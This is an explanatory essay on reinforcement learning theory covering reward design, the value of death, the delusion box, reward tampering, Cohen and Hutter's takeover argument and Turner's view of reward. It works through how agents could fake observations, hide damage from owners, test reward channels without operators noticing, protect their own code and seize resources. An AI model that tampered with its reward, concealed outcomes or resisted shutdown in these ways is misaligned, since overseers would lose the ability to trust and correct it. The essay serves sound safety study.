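u(x·h) = r(x) + γ(x) × u(h)

so that a history is worth the reward for its first step plus the discounted worth of the rest. With γ equal to 1 throughout, this is a plain sum. The fifth axiom is more demanding than it may look. With γ equal to 1, for example, it requires indifference about which of two equally likely histories an extra step delays, even if one of the histories is far better than the other.

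Aversion to risk causes a similar problem. Suppose an agent first receives 0 or 1 by the toss of a coin and then chooses between a further 0 and 1. The designer wants a high average total but subtracts 3 for each unit of variance. An agent that always chooses 1 averages 1.5 with a variance of 0.25, for a score of 0.75. An agent that chooses the opposite of its first reward always totals 1, for a score of 1. The best choice therefore depends on the earlier reward, which a policy based only on the current state can't take into account. Bowling and colleagues say that adding the missing information to the state solves this. That recovers the best policy but not the designer's whole ranking, because a penalty on variance also violates independence. Under this penalty, a sure 1 beats an even chance of 1 or 2. But if each option is offered with only a half chance, and a sure 3 otherwise, the ranking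 reverses, with the first scoring −1 and the second 0.19.

The difficulty with the two rooms disappears if the reward can depend on past actions. Suppose the environment gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent's action differs from its previous one. Both acceptable policies then receive 1 at every step after the first, and both unacceptable ones receive nothing. Legg and Hutter's environment that rewards alternating actions uses this rule. Since their rewards may depend on the whole history, the theorem of Abel and colleagues doesn't limit what a tester can ask for. Abel and colleagues concentrate on Markov rewards partly because history-based ones may be impractical to learn from, since the number of possible histories grows rapidly with their length.

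### Paying for changes in utility

Paying for changes in utility works for any goal that gives a number to each history. Write hₜ for the history after t steps and h₀ for the empty history before the first. The reward at step t is

rₜ = u(hₜ) − u(hₜ₋₁)

and over three steps the sum is

[u(h₁) − u(h₀)] + [u(h₂) − u(h₁)] + [u(h₃) − u(h₂)] = u(h₃) − u(h₀)

because everything in between cancels. The term u(h₀) is the same whatever the agent does, so a policy that maximises expected total reward also maximises expected final utility. The u in this formula must depend only on observations and actions, since a utility that counted the rewards themselves would make the definition circular.

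Suppose two robots each have three steps to serve tea, and their owner also cares about the crockery. One robot is careful. The other breaks a cup, hides the pieces and serves the tea in another cup.

| Step | Careful robot | u | Reward | Clumsy robot | u | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | | 0.5 | | | 0.5 | |
| 1 | fills the pot | 0.6 | 0.1 | fills the pot | 0.6 | 0.1 |
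| 2 | fetches a cup | 0.7 | 0.1 | breaks a cup | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| 3 | serves the tea | 1.0 | 0.3 | serves the tea | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Total | | | 0.5 | | | 0.1 |

Each total is 0.5 less than the final utility, so the totals rank the robots as the owner does. A reward for the tea alone would have been the same for both robots. The owner could also have given the whole reward at the end, with the same total, but rewarding each step gives the robot feedback on the broken cup straight away.

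The environment must be able to compute u. Bowling and colleagues point out that this generally takes a complete memory of the history, which a limited observer may not have. Somebody also has to choose the numbers, and Abel and colleagues quote Michael Littman and others as saying that it is challenging to put "a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork".

The agent must also weight all rewards equally. If it discounts later rewards, the terms no longer cancel, and the environment has to make each reward larger to offset the discount. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, a reward 100 steps ahead would have to be about 169 times larger.

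Negative rewards must also be possible, but Legg and Hutter allow only rewards between 0 and 1. When u lies between 0 and 1, no step can lower it by more than 1, so adding 1 to every reward makes them all non-negative. Dividing by 4 then keeps the total over three steps below 1. The careful robot gets 3.5/4 = 0.875 and the clumsy one 3.1/4 = 0.775, so their order is unchanged. This works because every history has three steps. If the robot could prolong the task, each extra step would add 1 before the division, at least as much as any improvement in utility could, so the robot would do best to put off finishing. With no limit on the number of steps, the total would also grow without bound. Adding less at each successive step would avoid this, but it would keep rewards non-negative only if the possible falls in utility shrank as well.

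When the future is infinite, an agent may have no best policy even if its utility function is computable. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe an environment with two actions that gives a single reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the step at which the agent first chooses action 1. Choosing it at step 10 gives 0.9 and at step 100 gives 0.99, so it is always better to wait one more step, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. Wyeth and Hutter guarantee a best policy by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which means roughly that a long enough beginning of any history must nearly determine its utility. Total reward in this environment is not continuous because, however long the agent has waited, the total may still end up close to 1 or exactly 0.

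Some goals explicitly concern the infinite future, such as that a machine should always eventually return to its charger. Engineers often write these in linear temporal logic, a language of formulas about what happens eventually or always. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that such formulas can produce a ranking of policies that no Markov reward can. It also shows that a Markov reward can sometimes put three policies in order where a formula can't, because with deterministic policies and environments a formula only separates the policies that satisfy it from those that don't.

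### The zero point when the interaction can end

Adding a constant to every reward can change which policy is best, as it does for the robot that puts off finishing. When every history has the same length, or none ever ends, the constant changes each policy's value by the same amount. When the agent's actions affect when a history ends, the constant can change some policies' values more than others.

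Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment is a small example. Action 1 pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but half the time it ends the interaction instead, and the step that ends it pays nothing. The weight of a reward at step t is 2^(−t), so the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and add up to 1. An agent that always chooses action 1 has a value of

1 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 1

An agent that always chooses action 2 is still in the game after t steps with probability 2^(−t). Its value is

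2 × (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/8 × 1/8 + …) = 2 × 1/3 = 2/3

so the safe action is better. Now subtract 3 from every reward, which makes them −2 and −1. The first agent's value falls by 3, to −2. The second agent expects to be present for only a third of the total weight, so its value falls by only 1, to −1/3. The dangerous action has become the better one, because it offers a way out of a game in which every move costs something.

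The reversal doesn't even require negative rewards. Subtracting c makes the values 1 − c and (2 − c)/3, which are equal at c = 1/2:

| Reward for action 1 | Reward for action 2 | Value of always 1 | Value of always 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.47 |
| −2 | −1 | −2 | −0.33 |

If the interaction could never end, always choosing action 2 would be worth exactly 1 more than always choosing action 1 in every row.

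*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) defines an agent's death as the point when the environment stops sending it percepts, and proves that for an agent that maximises value, this is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is 0 forever. The formula for value therefore sets the value of death at zero, though the designer may never have considered what it should be. An agent that knows its environment and has one action that would certainly kill it at once will avoid that action if rewards can't be negative and some other action has positive value, but will take it if all rewards are negative.

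The range of rewards therefore affects whether an agent prefers survival to death. On Legg and Hutter's scale from 0 to 1, no future is worse than death. Alexander and Hutter use a scale from −1 to 1, on which death is better than any future with a negative expected total. A designer who wants to shift the rewards safely can replace death with an explicit state and shift that state's reward too. If the perilous environment gives a reward of −3 at every step the agent would have missed by dying, always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3 − 3 ≈ −2.33, and action 1 is again the better choice.

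AIXI faces this issue even if its designer never mentions death. Some of its hypotheses are programs that stop printing percepts, and no general procedure can exclude them all. So the probabilities AIXI assigns to the possible next percepts sometimes add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for that interpretation and suggest that the missing probability could represent ignorance instead.

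On the death interpretation, death is the one event AIXI can never learn from. Suppose an agent thinks its environment is equally likely to be safe or to kill it with probability 1/2 at every step. After surviving ten steps, it will consider the safe environment 1,024 times as likely as the deadly one. It would reach the same conclusion if the environment were deadly and it had survived by luck. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk of death on the path it follows tends to zero, whatever the true risk. Its estimate for actions it has avoided need not change, so an AIXI that has always kept away from a cliff can still believe that the fall would kill it.

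They also suggest a use for negative rewards. An agent that wants to end its existence might do so once it became capable enough, before it became a danger to people, and the designer would not have to specify in advance how capable is too capable. They admit that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk and that giving it a fairly safe way to end its existence would be a serious design problem. The perilous environment is another reason for caution, because such an agent's rewards make it prefer whichever course ends the interaction sooner, even if it harms others.

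### Rewards for facts the agent cannot see

The clumsy robot hid the pieces of the cup, so its owner's goal depends on something that may not appear in any later observation. This does not prevent the goal from being expressed as a reward. Abel and colleagues allow Alice to know every detail of the environment while Bob sees very little of it. Bowling and colleagues extend their theorem to a designer who observes more than the agent does, by applying the axioms to the designer's histories instead of the agent's.

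In a simulated test, the designer gets this knowledge without extra work, because the program that simulates the kitchen has to keep track of every cup. The reward rule can read that record even if the robot has no camera pointing at the cupboard, or no camera at all. Similarly, in the Two Coins Game with the coins covered, the program that tosses the coins can reward a correct guess without revealing them. The agent may still be unable to work out what earns the reward, as sometimes happens with covered fair coins.

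In a real kitchen, someone has to count the cups. Counting takes time, and the reward can depend only on the result, which may be wrong. The owner doesn't have to count after every visit, because the hypothesis concerns expected reward. If the owner counts after one visit in ten, chosen at random, deducting 4 for a missing cup reduces the expected reward by the same amount as deducting 0.4 after every visit. The robot will learn about the deduction more slowly, and the calculation fails if the robot can predict which visits will be checked or interfere with the count. If nobody ever counts the cups, both robots receive the same reward, and their goal in this kitchen is only to serve tea.

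## When the agent can influence its own reward

The robot that broke a cup may find the notebook where its owner records the count. If it changes the entry, its reward rises but the cup stays broken. In the formalism this is a better policy, even though the owner would call it cheating. The notebook is part of the environment that produces the robot's rewards, and value is the sum of those rewards, however they came about.

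The same thing can happen in the Two Coins Game. Suppose the machine that runs the game has a fault that makes it pay a dollar when kicked, whatever the coins show. Guessing 1 earns 50 cents a round on average, and kicking earns a dollar. Suppose another designer builds a machine that rewards kicks on purpose. If both machines give the same probabilities for the next percept after every history and action, they are formally the same environment. Each policy has the same value in both, and AIXI would act the same way in both. Only the designers know whether the reward for kicking was intended.

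In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) accept that tampering with a reward function can't be identified from a standard description of states, actions and rewards alone. The description must also specify which part of the environment counts as the reward function and what its designer assumed the agent would leave alone.

Legg and Hutter placed the reward in the environment so that the agent could not simply give itself the maximum. But the agent's actions affect the environment, so it may still be able to do this. Sutton and Barto's rule that the agent must not be able to change its reward at will is a further condition, and someone has to ensure that the actual machine meets it.

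### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study an extreme case, in which the agent has complete control over what it perceives. They divide the environment into two parts. The inner environment is the world in which the designer wants something done, and it produces percepts in the usual way. Each percept then passes through the delusion box, which applies a function d to it, and the agent receives only the result:

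percept received = d(percept from the inner environment)

The agent writes d itself. Each of its actions has two parts, a program for the box and an ordinary action for the inner environment, which does not receive the program. At the start, d leaves observations and rewards unchanged. In the coin game, an agent could choose d(o, r) = (o, 1), which keeps the number of heads and replaces every reward with 1, so that (2, 0) arrives as (2, 1).

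The box stands for any shortcut of this kind, such as reprogramming the hardware that issues the reward. Ring and Orseau ask which of four agents would use it. All four plan as AIXI does, but they maximise different quantities:

- The reward-seeking agent maximises the reward in its percepts over a fixed number of future steps.
- The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached a particular goal. Each step of delay halves what this is worth.
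- The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it predicts its next percept correctly.
- The knowledge-seeking agent tries to have eliminated as much of the weight of its hypotheses as possible by some distant step.

For the reward-seeking agent, write P for the probability it gives to the existence of a box, and r for the average reward per step it expects if there is a box and it leaves the box alone. Using the box earns 1 per step if the box exists and at least 0 if it doesn't, so it is worth at least P. Leaving the box alone earns r if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't, so it is worth at most

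P × r + (1 − P) × 1 = 1 − P(1 − r)

The agent will therefore use the box once P > 1 − P(1 − r). Collecting the terms with P on the left gives P(2 − r) > 1, or

P > 1/(2 − r)

This is the latest point at which the agent starts using the box. The derivation favours honest work, because it assumes that such work would earn the maximum in a world without a box. If honest work earns r in either case, the agent uses the box as soon as P > r. The table compares the two thresholds:

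| Honest reward r | Threshold 1/(2 − r) | Threshold if honest work earns r with or without a box |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

A designer can delay the switch by giving high rewards for the intended task, because the agent then needs to be surer that the box exists. But unless the task already earns the full reward of 1, enough evidence of a box will make the agent switch. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to collect that evidence. The agent doesn't know in advance that its actions have two parts.

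The goal-seeking agent may need far less evidence. Suppose its goal is to see a cup of tea on the table. Making the tea takes ten steps, and faking the sight of it takes one. Making the tea is worth at most 2^(−10), and trying to fake it is worth at least P × 2^(−1), so the agent tries the fake once P exceeds 2^(−9), or about 0.002. This agent has no reward channel, but its built-in goal refers to what it observes, and the box controls that.

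A prediction-seeking agent also uses the box, because it can become sure that a box exists long before it identifies the true environment. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half the weight of the remaining hypotheses. If the true environment starts with a weight of 2^(−100), the agent may make about 100 errors before it identifies that environment. The environments that contain a box have more weight together than any one of them alone. If their total weight is 2^(−20), about 20 errors are enough to convince the agent that some box exists. It can then program the box to send the same percept forever and never make another error.

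A percept is useful to the knowledge-seeking agent only if some hypotheses failed to predict it. The agent wrote the box's program, so every hypothesis that includes a box predicts the output equally well, and none of them is eliminated. The inner environment can still surprise the agent, so the agent keeps observing it. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent will not use the box consistently, and that it is the only one of the four to behave as designed.

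They present their reasoning as "arguments", not full proofs. The argument for the knowledge-seeker covers only a version that already knows its environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. Even if they are right, a knowledge-seeker is little help to someone who wants a task done, such as making tea. Some knowledge-seekers can also get stuck on random noise. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, a thesis about a browser-based implementation of AIXI and its variants, tested several in small grid worlds. Two that looked for unpredictable percepts stopped exploring when they found a source of noise. A third, which looked for percepts that would change its hypotheses, explored normally.

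### Survival after the box

Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeking agent to a drug user who can still think clearly. The agent has to replace only its reward, so its observations can still reach it unchanged. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite their observations, which leaves them unable to perceive the world as it is.

The difference matters when the environment can also read and rewrite the agent's code. In the case Ring and Orseau analyse, the reward-seeking agent's original program sets the box to output 1, but the environment can replace the agent with a "simpleton" whose every action sets the box to output 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the original program is in place, so the agent maximises reward by keeping that program in place for as many steps as possible. An agent built only to preserve its own code would have the same best policy.

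Martin and colleagues' result about death supports the same conclusion. If death is equivalent to a reward of 0 forever, an agent that has secured a reward of 1 at every step would lose as much by dying as any agent could. Although the designer may have built it to play chess, its behaviour will now depend mostly on what could interrupt the reward signal.

Ring and Orseau are less sure about the goal-seeking agent, which must choose between faking its observations and watching for danger. They suggest it might first find a safe state, for example by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the box. If pursuing the real goal is itself dangerous, it may use the box sooner.

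### Inner and observed reward

To say what has gone wrong in these cases, the designer's view has to enter the mathematics. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, do this by giving each state two rewards. A principal, who may be a person or a program, looks at the state s of the world and issues an inner reward, u\*(s), according to what the principal really values. The agent receives an observed reward:

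observed reward = d_s(inner reward)

Here d_s is the self-delusion function, which works like Ring and Orseau's d except that it changes only the reward and is part of the state. As long as nobody has interfered with the signal, d_s does not change the reward, so the two rewards are equal.

In the chess example, the principal is a judge who issues a reward of 1 if the agent has won, −1 if it has lost and 0 otherwise. If the agent rewires its reward sensor to always report 1, it enters a state where d_s maps every inner reward to 1. The judge still issues 0 while the game is unfinished, but the agent receives 1.

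A reward-maximising agent values an action a at

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × B(r | s) × r

where the sum runs over states s and observed rewards r, B(s | a) is the agent's probability of reaching s by taking a, and B(r | s) is its probability of observing r there. The inner reward appears nowhere in the formula. Suppose the agent expects to win an honest game 70 per cent of the time and lose the rest, for an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If an attempt to rewire the sensor succeeds with probability p and otherwise costs it the game, the attempt averages p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. That is more than 0.4 whenever p is above 0.7. So a strong player needs a more reliable way to tamper than a weak one, just as a well-paid agent needs to be surer of the delusion box. (Everitt and Hutter go on to propose an agent that treats reward as evidence about u\*, which is one of several remedies that researchers have suggested.)

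### Changing the rule or its inputs

The self-delusion function shows that the signal has gone wrong but doesn't show where. In a real system, sensors gather information about the world, a program called the reward function turns that information into a number, and people may update the program. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs.

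They illustrate the first kind with a grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds there and no rocks. The agent's reward is

θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

and the two multipliers θ are themselves objects in the world. Stepping on one switches it between −1 and +1. The system starts with the wrong setting, which rewards rocks instead of diamonds, but it gets the right one if the agent passes the user. This gives three possible rewards for the same arrangement:

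| In the goal area | Intended reward | Reward at the initial setting | Reward with both multipliers at +1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One diamond | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| One rock | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| One of each | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The agent gets the most observed reward by setting both multipliers to +1 and collecting everything. Everitt and colleagues say the agent tampers with its reward function if it steps on a multiplier, but also if it avoids the correction by walking around the user, even though it doesn't touch the reward function in that case.

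In the second kind of tampering, the reward function stays as it was but receives false information. Another version of the grid world rewards the diamonds that appear in the agent's latest view of the goal area. The agent sees only four squares at a time, and on one special square it can add a fake diamond to its view, as if taping a small picture to the camera lens. The pictures move with the camera. The best policy is to cover all four squares with fake diamonds and then go and look at the goal area. (A fifth would clear the lens.)

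Their other examples include a bug in some versions of a Super Mario game that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular moves. A capable agent might use it to set its own score. In experiments in the 1950s, rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre pressed a button to stimulate it and neglected food and sleep. Both are cases of the first kind. A case of the second kind would be a self-driving car that finds a fault in its GPS receiver, appears to be at its destination and stops driving.

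Everitt and colleagues classify the delusion box as tampering with inputs. This fits the goal-seeking agent, which fakes the observations that its utility function takes as input. It fits the reward-seeking agent less well, because that agent overwrites the reward after it has been calculated, and Everitt and colleagues treat tampering with the reward program's output as tampering with the reward function.

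The two kinds also differ in what the agent loses by tampering. An agent that shares a camera with its reward function partly blinds itself by covering the lens, which gives it some reason not to. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent can cover that one and still see, so this reason disappears. A designer who installs a separate camera to supervise the agent may therefore strengthen its incentive to tamper.

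Some unintended ways of earning reward belong to neither kind. Ring and Orseau mention a robot rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, which learns to turn in circles. Its sensors and reward function work correctly, but the designer chose a poor rule. The clumsy robot in the kitchen is harder to classify. If it hides the pieces so that a count of visible breakages is zero, it has changed the relationship between the state of the cups and what the owner sees. A robot that closes a cupboard door also changes what the owner sees. Under Everitt and colleagues' definition, whether hiding the pieces is tampering depends on how much variation in this relationship the owner had allowed for.

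Everitt and colleagues say only that a standard agent "may" have an incentive to tamper. The incentive exists if the agent can tamper and doing so would raise its observed reward. To look for it, they draw a diagram of which variables can affect which, and check whether any path leads from an action to the reward through the reward function or its inputs. There is no incentive without such a path, but even when one exists, the agent may have no reason to use it, for instance because every state already earns the maximum.

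Aslanides demonstrated an agent that does use such a path, a version of AIXI that plans six steps ahead. A dispenser somewhere in a maze gives a modest reward. Another square changes the agent's sensors so that every later percept contains a reward of about 10^16, the largest whole number that JavaScript handles safely. The agent explores in search of the dispenser until this square is within six steps, then heads straight for the square. After that, every action brings the same reward, and the agent does nothing useful again.

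The demonstration confirms what the value formula implies, but its set-up makes the choice easy. With a reward of 10^16, even a tiny chance of success would justify the detour. The agent also headed for the square before it had stepped on it, so its model must already have included the effect of doing so. An agent outside a demonstration would have to discover for itself that its reward can stop matching the state of the world.

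### Two explanations for the same rewards

*Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, a 2022 paper by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably make this discovery. Cohen explains the reasoning in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

One thought experiment assumes away the problem of judging the world correctly. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that always accurately measures how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number in the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The designer hopes the agent will make the world better.

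At least two hypotheses explain the agent's rewards. In what Cohen calls the distal model, the reward equals the number on the box. In the proximal model, it equals the number the camera sees. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, the two numbers are the same. If both are 0.6, each model predicts a reward of 0.6, and Bayes' rule leaves the odds between them unchanged. The coin game whose rule changes after round 1,000 posed the same problem, but here the agent can choose when to test the models, by holding a card marked 1.0 in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.6 and the reward is 1.0, the result rules out the distal model.

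The same ambiguity arises without the magic box. If a person types in a number to say how satisfied they are, the reward may track their satisfaction or the number they enter. The agent's past observations fit both models as long as the person answers honestly. When an interviewer asks where the reward is really coming from, Cohen replies that both models are equally correct if the agent never interrupts the channel. Their predictions differ only for actions the agent hasn't taken.

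The argument needs at least these assumptions:

1. The agent can form hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as people can.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it will test two hypotheses if a test is cheap and the answer will matter for long enough.
3. It doesn't consider the distal model overwhelmingly more plausible than the proximal one from the start.
4. Some test that separates them is cheap.
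5. It is possible for the agent to gain lasting control over the number the camera sees.

The first assumption excludes many existing systems. Cohen accepts that a policy can do a narrow job well without reasoning about where reward comes from. Whether training gives language models the aim of getting reward is a separate question. His claim is about agents that must work out what earns reward in unfamiliar situations, as a player does in a new video game. He thinks many economically valuable tasks require this.

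### Whether the agent would run the test

The second, third and fourth assumptions together decide whether the agent ever holds up the card. Suppose it earns 0.6 per step by honest work and gives the proximal model a probability of 10 per cent. If that model is right, the card will earn 1 per step. Suppose also, to make the test expensive, that the step spent on it earns nothing if the distal model is right. The test then averages 0.1 instead of 0.6, a loss of 0.5. After it, the agent can expect an average of

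0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64

per step, a gain of 0.04. The test pays for itself if at least 13 steps remain. With a prior probability of one in a billion, about 1.5 billion steps would have to remain. A successful test would also carry the agent well past Ring and Orseau's threshold, which for an honest reward of 0.6 is about 0.71.

The prior probability therefore matters a lot, and Cohen concedes that the third assumption fails for some agents. One hypothesis that explains a chess program's rewards is that it gets them for winning. Another is that a computer on a planet called Earth simulates the game and issues a reward when it registers a win. The second hypothesis takes a much longer program to state, so the universal prior gives it a tiny weight. The chess program would also struggle to find a move that could test it. But an agent that works in the world has to model cameras and computers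 anyway, so the proximal model takes few extra bits and may take no more than the distal one.

One of the interviewers suggests teaching the agent the difference during training by sometimes covering the camera with a piece of paper and signaling that the resulting reward doesn't count. Cohen answers that the signal has to reach the agent through some physical device, such as a button. A revised proximal model, in which the reward is what the camera sees except when someone presses the button, then fits everything. The exception lengthens the proximal model but not the distal one, so the method does shift the odds. If the exception takes ten bits to state, the odds of the proximal model fall by a factor of about a thousand. In the numerical example, the test would then be worthwhile only if about 14,000 steps remained, instead of 13. That would deter an agent with a short task but not one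 that runs for years. Cohen says he would like people to investigate whether enough such exceptions could make the agent ignore the proximal model altogether.

The second assumption doesn't have to hold either. Cohen says he has designed an agent for which it fails, and that this may be why the agent is safe. He expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents for which it holds. Rational planning doesn't guarantee that an agent tests everything, since AIXI can stop exploring too early. Aslanides shows how this happens with one of Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors. His agent starts out nearly convinced that the squares around it are traps where it would lose 5 points per step forever, while waiting in the corner loses it 1. There are no traps, but the agent waits in the corner for the whole run and never finds out.

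An agent that expected its operators to switch it off for covering the camera might likewise leave the camera alone, and never learn whether they would have noticed. Cohen says that people would object to obvious tampering and turn the agent off, so an open test could lose it a lot of reward. He relies here on the fourth assumption, on the grounds that a brilliant agent can usually think of an experiment that would lose it little. I find this plausible for an agent with many possible actions and little supervision, but less so for one whose every action somebody reviews. Even supervision may not be enough, though, because the agent can learn from accidents. If an insect lands on the lens and the program misreads a 0.6 as 0.8, the agent will receive a reward of 0.8. If it has other evidence that the box displayed 0.6, it can learn what the experiment would have shown without running it.

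The other interviewer asks why we can't simply tell the agent to make the world better. Cohen replies that a reward-maximising program selects actions by predicting rewards, and a sentence of text has no obvious place in that calculation. He adds that he hasn't seen a convincing way to include it, though that doesn't make it impossible.

### What follows from a successful test

Once the agent has ruled out the distal model, the quality of the world matters to it only as far as it affects the number in front of the camera. Cohen argues that the agent's best policy is to take over the world, if that is possible, and use all available resources to protect its control of the number. In an article for The Decoder, he and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

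The interviewer objects that something much smaller would be enough, such as sealing off the room and holding up the card. "But what if a comet comes?" Cohen asks. An agent that maximises expected reward over the next million years will prefer a one in ten million chance of losing control to a one in a million chance. People eventually stop because further effort is a burden to them, but effort matters in the agent's calculation only if it reduces reward.

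This step needs a long horizon as well as the fifth assumption. Better protection that reduces the risk from one in a million to one in ten million adds less than a millionth of the reward at stake, so it is worthwhile only if the agent gives up less reward than that to get it. If the agent discounts at γ = 0.95, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 5 × 10^(−23) of an immediate one, so a defence that takes 1,000 steps to build is worth almost nothing. Such an agent might still cover the camera with the card, because that brings reward immediately.

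The interviewer also asks why the agent would interfere only with what the camera sees, when altering its own code to register the maximum reward seems easier than conquering the world. Cohen had mentioned another hypothesis, that the reward equals the number sent down a wire after the program has read the picture. He replies that an agent following the camera model has no reason to value a change to its code, because the change would not affect the number the camera sees. Once the agent is almost certain of receiving the maximum reward forever, it also has little reason to risk opening up its own computer. And if its reward did depend on a single memory cell, setting that cell to the maximum would not be enough, because people might switch the machine off the next day.

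## Where the reward goes when language models are trained

Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent, like Cohen's, receives its rewards as input and plans to get more. In the usual method of training language models, the reward goes instead to a program called the optimiser, and the model itself need not receive it. The optimiser uses the reward to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine what the model writes.

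### The update rule

A language model is a policy. Given a prompt x, it writes an answer y with some probability π(y | x). During reinforcement learning, the model answers a prompt, a grader turns the answer into a reward R, and the optimiser applies an update of this form:

θ ← θ + α × (R − b) × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here θ stands for the weights and α for the step size. The baseline b is often the average reward of several answers to the same prompt. The last factor is the direction to move the weights to make the answer y more probable. The update therefore makes an answer more likely if its reward was above the baseline and less likely if it was below.

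Researchers call this a policy-gradient method because the updates, averaged over many answers, move the weights in the direction that increases expected reward. REINFORCE is the basic version. PPO and GRPO, which developers use for language models, add refinements such as limits on how much one update can change the weights.

The Two Coins Game needs only three weights, one for each guess. The probability of a guess is proportional to e raised to the power of its weight, and the weights start equal, so each guess has a probability of 33 per cent. A player who guesses at random wins a third of the time, so we set b to 1/3. We also set α to 1. If the player guesses 1 and wins, the update raises the probability of guessing 1 to 49 per cent. If the player guesses 1 and loses, it falls to 26 per cent. The policy never takes the reward as input. The update only changes how likely it is to guess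 1, and that change remains even if the rewards stop.

If AIXI's percepts contained no rewards, its formula would have nothing to maximise. But a developer can switch off the grader after training a language model, and the model will go on answering as before.

Legg and Hutter's framework still fits the training process if the model and the optimiser together count as the agent, since the pair receives rewards and adapts to them. The model alone, with fixed weights and no rewards in its prompt, is a policy that ignores reward, like the obedient agent that scores zero on Alexander and Hutter's symmetric measure. The delusion box arguments concern agents that plan to increase a reward, so they apply to a trained model only if training has given it that aim.

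### Rewards fed back as input

Some systems use the reward both as an input to the network and as a training signal. In 2016 Yan Duan and colleagues introduced RL², which trains a neural network with a memory. At each step the network receives the new observation, its last action and the reward for that action. It keeps its memory through several attempts at the same task, while a policy-gradient optimiser adjusts its weights to raise the total reward over those attempts. The training covers many tasks, and the network learns to use its memory to adapt to new ones, so its weights can stay fixed afterwards.

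A variant of the coin game shows why training would favour a network that uses the reward it receives. Suppose half of all games pay for right guesses and the other half for wrong ones, always with fair coins. A network that can't see the payments earns 5 on average over ten rounds whatever it does, because across the two kinds of game every guess pays half the time. A network that sees both the coins and the payment knows the rule after one round. It then guesses 1 if right guesses pay and 0 if wrong guesses pay, which earns 0.5 or 0.75 a round. Its average total is

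0.5 + 9 × 0.625 = 6.125

This network depends on the reward but doesn't necessarily pursue it. It may treat a reward after a right guess only as a cue to guess 1 from then on, as it might treat a green light. Training on a much wider range of games would make a general rule such as "repeat whatever is rewarded" more useful than a list of cues, and a network that followed such a rule would be closer to AIXI.

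Large language models can do something similar without special training. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning. In a 2025 experiment by Song, Moeini and colleagues, a language model attempted a task, received a numerical score, and tried again with all its earlier answers and their scores in the prompt. The tasks included the Game of 24, in which the player has to make 24 from four given numbers. The model's answers improved as the list of earlier answers and scores grew, although its weights never changed.

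A model playing ARC-AGI-3 is in much the same position, because its weights stay fixed and its input shows when it has completed a level.

### Turner's argument

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that we should not by default expect a model that never received its reward in training to come to pursue it. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without the reward.

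The main example is a robot that learns to put trash in a bin. Whenever it does so, a person presses a button that triggers an update. At that moment the robot's computations are about trash, such as recognising it and grabbing it, so the update strengthens those computations. None of them are about the button, so the update doesn't strengthen any tendency to seek it.

Later the robot becomes clever enough to understand what the button does. It could press the button itself, but that would make it more likely to press the button again, and its training has given it no reason to want that. If it cares about putting trash away, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because it can foresee that pressing it would make it neglect trash. Turner thinks people usually avoid this kind of shortcut for the same reason, because they care about things like dogs and the shortcut would make them stop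 caring.

Turner answers the objection that training selects for high reward by arguing that it selects equally for whatever always accompanies high reward. If the robot gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet it did not produce people whose overriding aim is to maximise it.

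Some theorems also guarantee that certain learning algorithms end up with the policy that earns the most reward. Turner answers that their conditions don't hold in practice, because they require exploration so thorough that a real agent would soon destroy itself. An agent that never tries the button gets no update in favour of pressing it.

Turner also claims that reward should be understood as a way to shape the agent, not as a statement of how good an outcome is, and that a trainer should choose rewards for the habits they will build. The update rule supports part of this. If b is the average reward for the same prompt, rewards of 10 and 11 have the same effect as rewards of 0 and 1, so a reward's size means nothing by itself. But the differences still rank the answers, and the expected update still increases expected reward. As one commenter on the essay suggested, reward can be the target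 of the training procedure without being the target of the trained policy.

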